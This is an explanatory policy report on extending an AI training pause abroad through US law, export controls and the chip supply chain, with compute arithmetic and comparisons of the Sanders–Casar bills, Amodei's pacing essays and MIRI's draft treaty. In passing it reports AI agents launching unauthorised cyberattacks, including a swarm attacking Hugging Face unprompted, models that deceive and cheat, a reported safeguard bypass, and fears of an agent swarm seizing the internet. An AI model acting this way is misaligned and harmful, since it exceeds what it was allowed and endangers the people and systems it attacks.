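# Extending an AI Pause Abroad through US Law and the Chip Supply Chain

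## What a pause on training would have to reach, and who makes the chips

An AI pause is a binding halt or limit on training AI systems above a stated level of computing or capability. A promise by companies to develop AI more slowly is called pacing, and does not count as a pause. In training, a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised processors, called AI chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it performs well. Engineers measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

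People who want a pause disagree about where to draw the line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal under this ban. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from the campaign group PauseAI, instead defines a pause by its result, as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. That definition is closer to what worries people, but a regulator cannot apply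 it to a training run that has not happened yet.

### Why one country is not enough

If the United States only banned large training runs on its own soil, American developers could rent data centres abroad and train there, while foreign competitors could keep training where they are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a US-only pause. Under a joint US–Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to reach the same point.

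The six-month figure measures how far behind Chinese companies were in late 2025 and does not account for what rivals would do once the leader stopped. If they learn by copying the leader, they might slow down too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, looked for signs of this in the accounts of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. The gap could also close in less than six months if researchers left the paused companies and took their methods with them.

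PauseAI does not expect any country to pause alone, because the country that slows down bears the economic cost while everyone shares the gain in safety. Both groups conclude that only an international agreement would work. The United States might partly achieve a pause without one, if its rules could cover work that moves abroad.

### Why proposals target training

A large training run is hard to hide. By PauseAI's account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at about $10,000 each, or roughly $250 million before the building and electricity. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the chips used to train it. A limit on training also lets people keep using the AI they already have, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

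The distinction is less clear in practice because the same chips are used for research and for serving customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An inspector who finds a hall full of AI chips therefore still has to determine how they are being used. At the three companies whose spending Epoch AI could compare, final training runs took a minority of research computing, and experiments took much of the rest. A cap on the size of a single run would leave most of that research unrestricted, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research as well.

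Once a trained model can do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments have to control the model's use too. The US government has already acted on a milder version of that worry. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards. The restrictions did not stop anyone from training new models.

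### Three routes of US reach

Washington could reach past its own borders through a developer's home, through its business or through its chips.

A US pause could most easily reach developers at home. Of the developers Epoch AI tracks, the five with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All are American companies or parts of one, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An order to the parent company could cover its training runs in any country. Epoch AI's central estimates range from about 600,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million at OpenAI, and add up to about 6 million for the five. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents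 are in operation worldwide, with wide uncertainty. A pause that bound only those five developers would therefore leave out more than half of the world's AI computing power, some of it held by companies that would like to catch up.

A developer based outside the United States may still sell to American customers, raise American money or rent American computers, and Washington could make all of that conditional on obeying a pause. How well this works depends on how much the developer has to lose. A company that earns half its revenue in the United States would be reluctant to give up that business, but a company that relies on its home market, or that gives its models away as DeepSeek does, might be more willing to.

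The remaining route is through chips. A developer with no American office, customer or investor still needs thousands of them, and almost all the good ones are US-linked, meaning the US government claims authority over them, wherever they are made, because of American design, software or manufacturing tools. How far that claim holds up in law is a separate question. Of the three routes, only this one affects what a developer is physically able to do. But it works best on chips that haven't been delivered yet. A company that already has its chips can keep training on them unless someone finds them, and the route may not reach a company that buys from Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer.

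### One chip, from software to data centre

The H100 is an American design, but a Taiwanese factory makes the processor using Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and most of the memory beside it comes from South Korea. People often call these chips American-made, which is misleading.

An AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, and engineers need design software to lay them out. Most of that software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Nvidia's engineers in California use such tools to design its processors. Nvidia accounted for 67% of world AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18% and Amazon for 11%, according to Stanford figures that American Action Forum reproduces. The think tank presents these as the share of computing that US firms control, but the figures appear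 to count chips by designer. Nvidia sells most of the chips it designs, so the figures are weak evidence of who holds them. Nvidia's lead over other American designers may be shrinking. An analyst at KB Securities expects it to account for 38% of demand for AI memory in 2027, almost level with Google at 37%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

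To turn the design into silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands makes every EUV machine, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers. American firms are strong in this equipment, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are three of the five big equipment makers. According to industry figures cited by American Action Forum, the United States accounted for 41% of chipmaking equipment by value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. American tools are a large part of why a chip made in Taiwan can count as US-linked.

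Wafer fabrication is the step in which a factory builds circuits onto discs of silicon. TSMC of Taiwan dominates this step, though the size of its lead depends on what one counts.

- TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors of the kind that AI chips use, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.
- Its share of all contract chipmaking, including parts for cars and televisions, was 75% in the third quarter of 2026. That is a Counterpoint Research figure, which Lahiri, in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, reports alongside about 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, the leading Chinese factory owner.
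- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) has TSMC at 72.5% one quarter earlier.
- IDC (2026) expected only 44% for the year, because it measures a broader industry that takes in firms making their own designs.

Of the four figures, the 90% matters most for a pause but is also the roughest. According to the same treaty notes, most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

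AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor so that it doesn't have to wait for data. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron, the one American firm, at 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Either way, the two Korean companies hold about four-fifths of the market.

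Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this itself, using a method it calls CoWoS. IDC reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month, but there is no reliable figure for its market share. PauseAI says another Taiwanese company, ASE, is probably the largest packager of AI chips, but its page relies on older figures. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the packaged chips in servers, usually eight H100s to a server. More companies compete in server assembly than in the earlier steps, so pressure would be less effective there.

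American companies also own most of the servers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, so an order to a handful of owners would also reach many companies that rent from them.

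Not all advanced AI chips are made abroad. TSMC's plant in Arizona already produces Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, and Lahiri reports that TSMC has committed $265 billion to expanding in the United States.

### How many chips a training run takes

The number of chips in a run follows from three things: how fast each chip works, how much of that speed the developer manages to use, and how long the run lasts. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. One H100 therefore delivers

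10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 of them. The same sum gives the other rows below.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold of Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 3 |
| Ban threshold of Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| Worked example | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
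| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. Larger runs could be missing from the list, since developers of closed models (those not released for download) have said little about training compute since early 2025, and a general search found no published estimate for any closed model of 2026. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. These estimates are good enough for spotting trends but are rather weak evidence that a developer broke a legal limit. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to 800,000 H100s running for 90 days. The largest data centre that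 Epoch AI lists, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so a run of that size is plausible but unconfirmed.

The 90-day training run is also an assumption. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half the chips and, according to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, which would make it less accurate to say that inspectors should look for "a few large places".

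A pause is much harder to enforce if it sets a lower limit on training compute. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP takes tens of thousands of chips, which only well-funded organisations have, while 10²⁴ FLOP takes a few hundred, which would fit in one ordinary server room. Outsiders also lack a full list of models at that scale. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models at 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections. Scher and colleagues try to address this by allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

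Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 32,000 is about one in every 600. Even if the United States controlled 99% of the world's AI chips, 200,000 would remain out of reach, more than enough to train another Grok 4. This is why Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

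## The case for carrying a pause abroad through US law and chips

People who want to use American leverage over AI abroad have proposed three different plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies in Congress would stop advanced training in the United States and use export controls against the same work elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would slow American companies down and keep chips away from China so that the United States keeps its lead despite the delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the United States and China stop together, and would use the narrow chip supply chain mainly to track who has the chips. All of them think computing power is the input a frontier developer can least do without, but they disagree about whether the policy should target China or include it as a partner.

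### Pause at home and use export controls abroad

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the advanced AI that might lead to it.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the pause covers systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department had its full staff and its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Reaching the threshold takes about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days. Grok 4 used about fifty times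 that much computing, while DeepSeek-R1 used less than half of it and would have stayed legal. The ban on modification would also apply when developers wanted to repair weak safeguards. Unless the final text made an exception, they would have to leave those faults in place or withdraw the model.

The scope of the permanent ban is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is stricter, requiring a system to exceed human performance in most domains. Under either wording, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity.

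The difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether the ban applies to models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has traits the bill would ban. That seems right for at least one trait. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, the bill would also forbid systems that show warning signs such as unauthorised cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents carried out such attacks in the summer of 2026.

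According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, executives who recklessly break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Sanders and Casar's bill would also punish attempts to get around the pause, so an American company that moved a training run to another country might still face these penalties. A foreign developer with no American staff or property would have little to fear from them.

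The bill's international clause is the part that matters for that developer. It would become US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the clause leaves the means open and does not mention chips, name countries or set a deadline. Because it targets superintelligence rather than all training above the pause's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a French or Chinese company could train well above that limit without conflicting with the policy, unless US officials decided that it was on the way to superintelligence. HK01 suggests that the clause might lead to restrictions on countries that keep building such systems outside an international framework. That reading is plausible, but the sponsors' summary does not commit anyone to such restrictions.

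An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), goes much further on chips. Sanders introduced it on 25 March and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Most of the bill concerns a ban on building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a list of protections for the public. But section 4 would also order the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, if the buyer would use it in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models at scale.

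The prohibition also covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. "Hardware" includes semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and storage, so a buyer could not avoid the rule by ordering finished servers instead of chips.

Of these proposals, this comes closest to carrying a restriction abroad through chips. A country that wants the hardware has to change its laws first, and the section does not single out China. The restriction falls short of a pause, though, because the moratorium stops only construction, and a company could keep training in the data centres it already has.

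A foreign government would also have to match laws that cover far more than safety. They require government approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, no increase in household electricity bills, no public subsidies, local consent and union jobs. A country that banned all training above 10²⁴ FLOP but subsidised its data centres might not qualify. Probably no country has comparable laws in force, so exports of AI chips would stop almost everywhere on the day the bill became law. American data centres could not install the chips either, because of the ban on upgrades, and Nvidia would have very few customers left for its main product.

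PauseAI argues that cutting off chips could work because frontier training needs thousands of them, and several steps in making them depend on only one to three companies each. A government that controls one of those steps can hold up every later step without having to find each developer's data centre. However, PauseAI proposes this as a way to enforce an international pause, not as a substitute for one.

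Anyone who wants to pause at home first and rely on export controls for the rest of the world has to accept several premises:

- Washington can stop its own companies, including their work abroad.
- Foreign developers cannot replace US-linked chips for as long as the pause lasts.
- US officials can find out who is using exported chips, and for what.
- Other governments would rather copy the American rules than go without the chips.
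- The chips already abroad are too few to build superintelligence.

The last premise may hold for superintelligence, but it fails for the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest American ones held about 29% of the world's AI computing power, or nearly six million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold. Some of those owners are also American, but a foreign company needs only 3,200 H100s to reach the threshold in three months. Export controls on new chips could limit how far foreign developers went past the threshold, but could not stop them from reaching it.

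Neither bill is close to becoming law. The superintelligence bill is in committee in both the Senate (S. 5493) and the House (H.R. 10538). When it was introduced, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, said a pause should be at the top of the party's agenda on the first day. The sponsors will have to introduce the bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. They would also need the signature of a president who has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, or enough votes to override his veto.

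### Slow down at home and keep chips from China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

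His answer is pacing and not a pause. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training, but would take enough time to make their models safe and would let outsiders check that they had. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
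2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes a slowdown that gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

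Two months later, Amodei (2026) went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. His proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for frontier models, and Anthropic has begun with a delay of its own.

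Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, reports that Amodei asks Congress for three bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. AI OVERWATCH, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* bill, has sponsors from both parties and would make BIS require a licence for exporting certain chips. The controls are meant to make up for the time that American companies lose, but none of these measures would oblige a Chinese company to stop training.

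A simple calculation shows why Amodei needs them. Suppose American companies work at half their usual speed. To gain an extra year, they must do this for two years, making one year's progress in that time. Suppose the nearest Chinese company starts six months behind, which was MIRI's estimate for late 2025. At full speed, it would catch up after one year. For the American lead to last the whole two years, Chinese progress would have to fall below three-quarters of its usual speed. Even a single delay of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of a six-month lead. Real progress is less steady, but any slowdown that binds only the leading side reduces its lead.

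Whether chip controls can slow China that much depends on how strongly computing power determines a model's quality. Anthropic has long argued that the link is strong. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic described computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and attributed the democracies' large lead in it to their innovation and to export controls.

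Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these controls would hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Some writers without that interest agree with the premise. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that model quality depends mainly on training compute, and that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are not strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently.

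The same essay contains a difficulty for Amodei's plan. Most advances in methods spread quickly between the United States and China, or one side steals them, so a lead in methods is short-lived and the American lead has to rest on chips. But if China owes much of its progress to American advances, a slowdown in the United States would hold China back as well. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, argues that slower American progress would have this effect because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. Epoch AI compared MiniMax and Z.ai and found signs of copying at only one of them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

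Amodei's plan therefore works only if computing power stays decisive, the controls hold, China does not make enough good chips of its own during the slowdown, and companies use the extra time to make their models safer. Amodei would rather continue with training that he considers risky than stop and let an authoritarian government reach the same capabilities first. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape anyone's control has much less reason to care who builds it.

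### Stop together with China and track the chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent both countries from building superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. Because neither government trusts the other, the draft relies on inspection.

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. It also requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP and sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. Without the post-training limit, a developer could keep improving an existing powerful model without starting a large run from scratch.

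Inspectors cannot enforce such low limits if chips are scattered across thousands of ordinary server rooms. Each government would therefore have to find the AI chips on its territory and bring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a registered facility. MIRI calls this consolidation, and it is the part of the plan that deals with existing chips. Countries would keep their chips, which could go on running existing models for customers while inspectors checked that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run.

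Under production monitoring, inspectors would count new AI chips as they left the factories and follow them to registered facilities. The supply chain is narrow, so they would have only a few plants to watch. They could also check the chip count against memory sales. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a memory maker that sold many more stacks than the declared processors could use would have to explain where the rest went.

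The agreement would include chips from SMIC and Huawei in the same count, which is a large advantage over export controls. US law can restrict what goes into China, but American officials have no right to inspect a Chinese factory that makes chips for Chinese customers. Under the agreement, both countries would let inspectors in.

MIRI's draft agreement still includes some coercion. Coalition members would stop supplying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. If a country still tried to build what the agreement forbids, members could take what the draft calls protective actions, which start with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or military force. A country that refused to join would be cut off from both the Chinese and American supply chains, so it would have far fewer alternative suppliers than under American controls alone. Smaller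 states might reasonably object that two nuclear powers had written the rules for them.

The premises differ from those of the two American plans:

- Both governments come to believe that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it.
- Dangerous training needs enough chips in one place, or in a few places, for inspectors to notice.
- Governments can find most of the chips that manufacturers have already sold.
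- Each side accepts foreign inspectors in its data centres and chip factories.
- The coalition can keep outsiders from gathering enough chips to matter.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the hotline, though it does not require either country to open its data centres to the other.

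Waiting for that political will is risky. Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the option of stopping AI development in this way. Inspectors can find dangerous training by tracking chips only while that training needs a lot of them. If better methods cut the computing required, or let developers spread a run over many small sites, inspectors would have far more places to search. Every month of untracked chip sales also adds to the stock they would later have to find. If he is right, governments should start registering chips and training inspectors now, even before deciding whether they want a pause.

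Some people who have not called for a pause want similar preparations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. It says this would create "option value" by keeping cooperation possible if governments later need it. IFP also cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In the same list, however, it urges Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States, which is the opposite of what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want.

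### Does denying chips to China help or hinder an agreement?

The three plans have incompatible rules on who can get chips. Under the data-centre bill, a country can obtain hardware by passing comparable laws. Under the MIRI agreement, a country that joins can have chips as long as inspectors can see them. Amodei would keep the export controls even while the United States sought China's cooperation on safety, so China could not obtain chips by agreeing to limit its training. The data-centre bill would also do little for China unless Washington lifted its existing controls on chip exports there.

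A restriction gives a government a reason to change course only if changing course ends the restriction. If China will not get the chips whatever it does, it needs another reason to sign. Fear of superintelligence might be enough, or the wish to see the leading American companies stop, but the United States would have given up its most obvious offer.

A reasonable reply is that chips are hard to take back. If China received a million of them in exchange for a promise and then broke it, it would be in a much better position to race than before. Offering chips in trade could also weaken the controls, because allied governments and companies that expect Washington to bargain them away have less reason to give up Chinese customers now.

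Denying China chips might even make an agreement easier to reach. Inspectors would have fewer chips to find, and a longer American lead would give negotiators more time. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that supporting export controls and fearing a race "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. He also expected DeepSeek's ability to keep making near-frontier models to depend on how many chips it could get. If he is right on both points, export controls reduce the danger of a close race whether or not there is an agreement.

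Restrictions on chip sales may also make an agreement less likely. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them, and the factories it builds will be outside the reach of American law. Chinese leaders could also suspect that the United States, after years of trying to hold China back, wants a pause only to preserve its own lead.

The history of chip controls cannot settle how a government would respond if it could have chips in return for accepting inspectors. The United States designed the controls to hold China back, and did not promise to lift them if China limited its training. China's response shows how a government behaves when it is denied chips without such an offer, and is much weaker evidence of how one would behave if the offer were made.

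### Does the United States have to stop first?

Sanders's bill would pause American AI development immediately, without waiting for China, and then seek agreements and export controls. When people are racing towards a cliff, he said at the bill's introduction, "You hit the brakes". A country can pause without anyone's permission, and once it has, it can more credibly ask others to do the same.

Company leaders who support a pause or slowdown have usually done so on the condition that others join. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. The announcement also quotes Amodei, who a month later strongly backed an attempt at a slowdown, provided other countries did the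 same. His later essays reject a pause, though they go further on slowing down, since Anthropic has acted on some of his proposals without waiting for others.

Amodei could still favour a pause that included China. If every country stopped, his fear that an authoritarian state develops AI first would no longer apply, but his other two objections, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, still would. Mowshowitz asks Amodei in thezvi to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if it covered all the relevant parties. If China is the real obstacle, a verified agreement would remove it, and Amodei and MIRI could both support a pause. If the other objections are enough on their own, American leverage over chips will not persuade him to support one, however well it works.

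MIRI wants the US and China to stop together, because it expects a Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project now suggests that starting at home and then expanding abroad may be good, although its earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Its suggestion is about pacing AI development, though, and a country that has only slowed down can wait longer for others than one that has stopped.

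How long the United States could safely wait depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If most of it does, Chinese companies would slow down soon after the American ones stopped, and Sanders's order of events would be much safer. If little of it does, American negotiators would have about six months to get inspectors into Chinese data centres and chip factories before a Chinese developer caught up. In that case, they would probably need to agree on most of the terms before the pause began.

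## The case that the leverage is weak or defeats itself

Sceptics doubt that the US can keep control of the chip supply, or that controlling it would be enough to extend a pause abroad. Some argue that withholding chips pushes China to make its own, or buyers in friendly countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. Others argue that chips matter less every year, or that researchers and money would leave for countries outside the pause.

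Some of these objections conflict with each other. If chips hardly matter any more, the United States loses little when China learns to make them. Most of the people who raise these objections are arguing about how to compete with China, and several of their points become stronger or weaker when the aim is a pause.

### Denying chips to China speeds up its chip industry

In a statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he and Nvidia have a financial interest in the Chinese market, which he has valued at $50 billion. According to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he accepts that national security must set limits on sales, and he wants Americans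 to get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

Huang explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*. He argues that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and volume to improve its next chip. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China and that they build on Nvidia's software platform today. If the change in hardware moves them to Huawei's platform, Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, will run best on Huawei's chips. A company in Africa or Southeast Asia that adopts such a model then has a reason to buy the chips too.

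Selling chips to China would reverse each step. Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot, and he has a genuine strategy*, a commentary that takes Huang's side, calls this "revenue denial" because each order Nvidia wins in China takes revenue from a Chinese rival.

If the argument is right and the United States refuses to sell chips to China, Huawei should improve faster than it otherwise would, Chinese developers should start releasing models for Huawei's chips first, and buyers elsewhere should follow. If the United States sells, Nvidia should keep a large share of the Chinese market and Chinese chipmakers should grow more slowly.

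If so, Washington could use its leverage to extend a pause only about once. Foreign developers depend on American chips while they can buy them freely, but cutting them off gives their countries an incentive to start building replacements, which would eventually end that dependence. A worldwide pause would give many countries besides China the same incentive. How much this matters depends on how long the pause has to last, since a five-year pause could end before a replacement that takes ten years to build is ready. Dependence is also useful only to a government prepared to stop sales, which Huang advises against.

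Patel, playing devil's advocate, replied that timing matters more than self-reliance. Chinese factories are limited to an older manufacturing process because they lack EUV machines, and he cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. Chips sold now would help Chinese companies train better models in the next few years, which he considers critical, while a stronger Chinese chip industry would help them only later.

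Patel also doubted that sales create dependence. Tesla and Apple sold good products in China for years, and Chinese carmakers and phone makers thrived anyway. Huang answered that drivers can change brands easily but programmers cannot. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. His argument is stronger for small businesses than for frontier developers, which can afford that work and are the companies a pause has to stop.

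Beijing may also want self-reliance whatever Washington does, and selling chips to China cannot keep it dependent if its government refuses them. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, opposes the controls but acknowledges that China discourages its companies from buying Nvidia chips and launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. When the United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, the Chinese government restricted them, according to a company filing described in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

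Huang's defenders could say that Beijing became so determined only after the United States began its sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China's AI self-reliance* supports that reading, calling domestic substitution a "non-negotiable necessity" because a new US rule could cut off supplies overnight. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in telling Americans that their controls backfire. If fear of a cutoff is the real motive, selling chips again would not remove it, because Washington could change its mind.

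Whether the controls defeat themselves depends on how much they speed up the growth of China's chip output. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030. It compares a scenario in which Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers with one in which it enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and rented computing.

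| US policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

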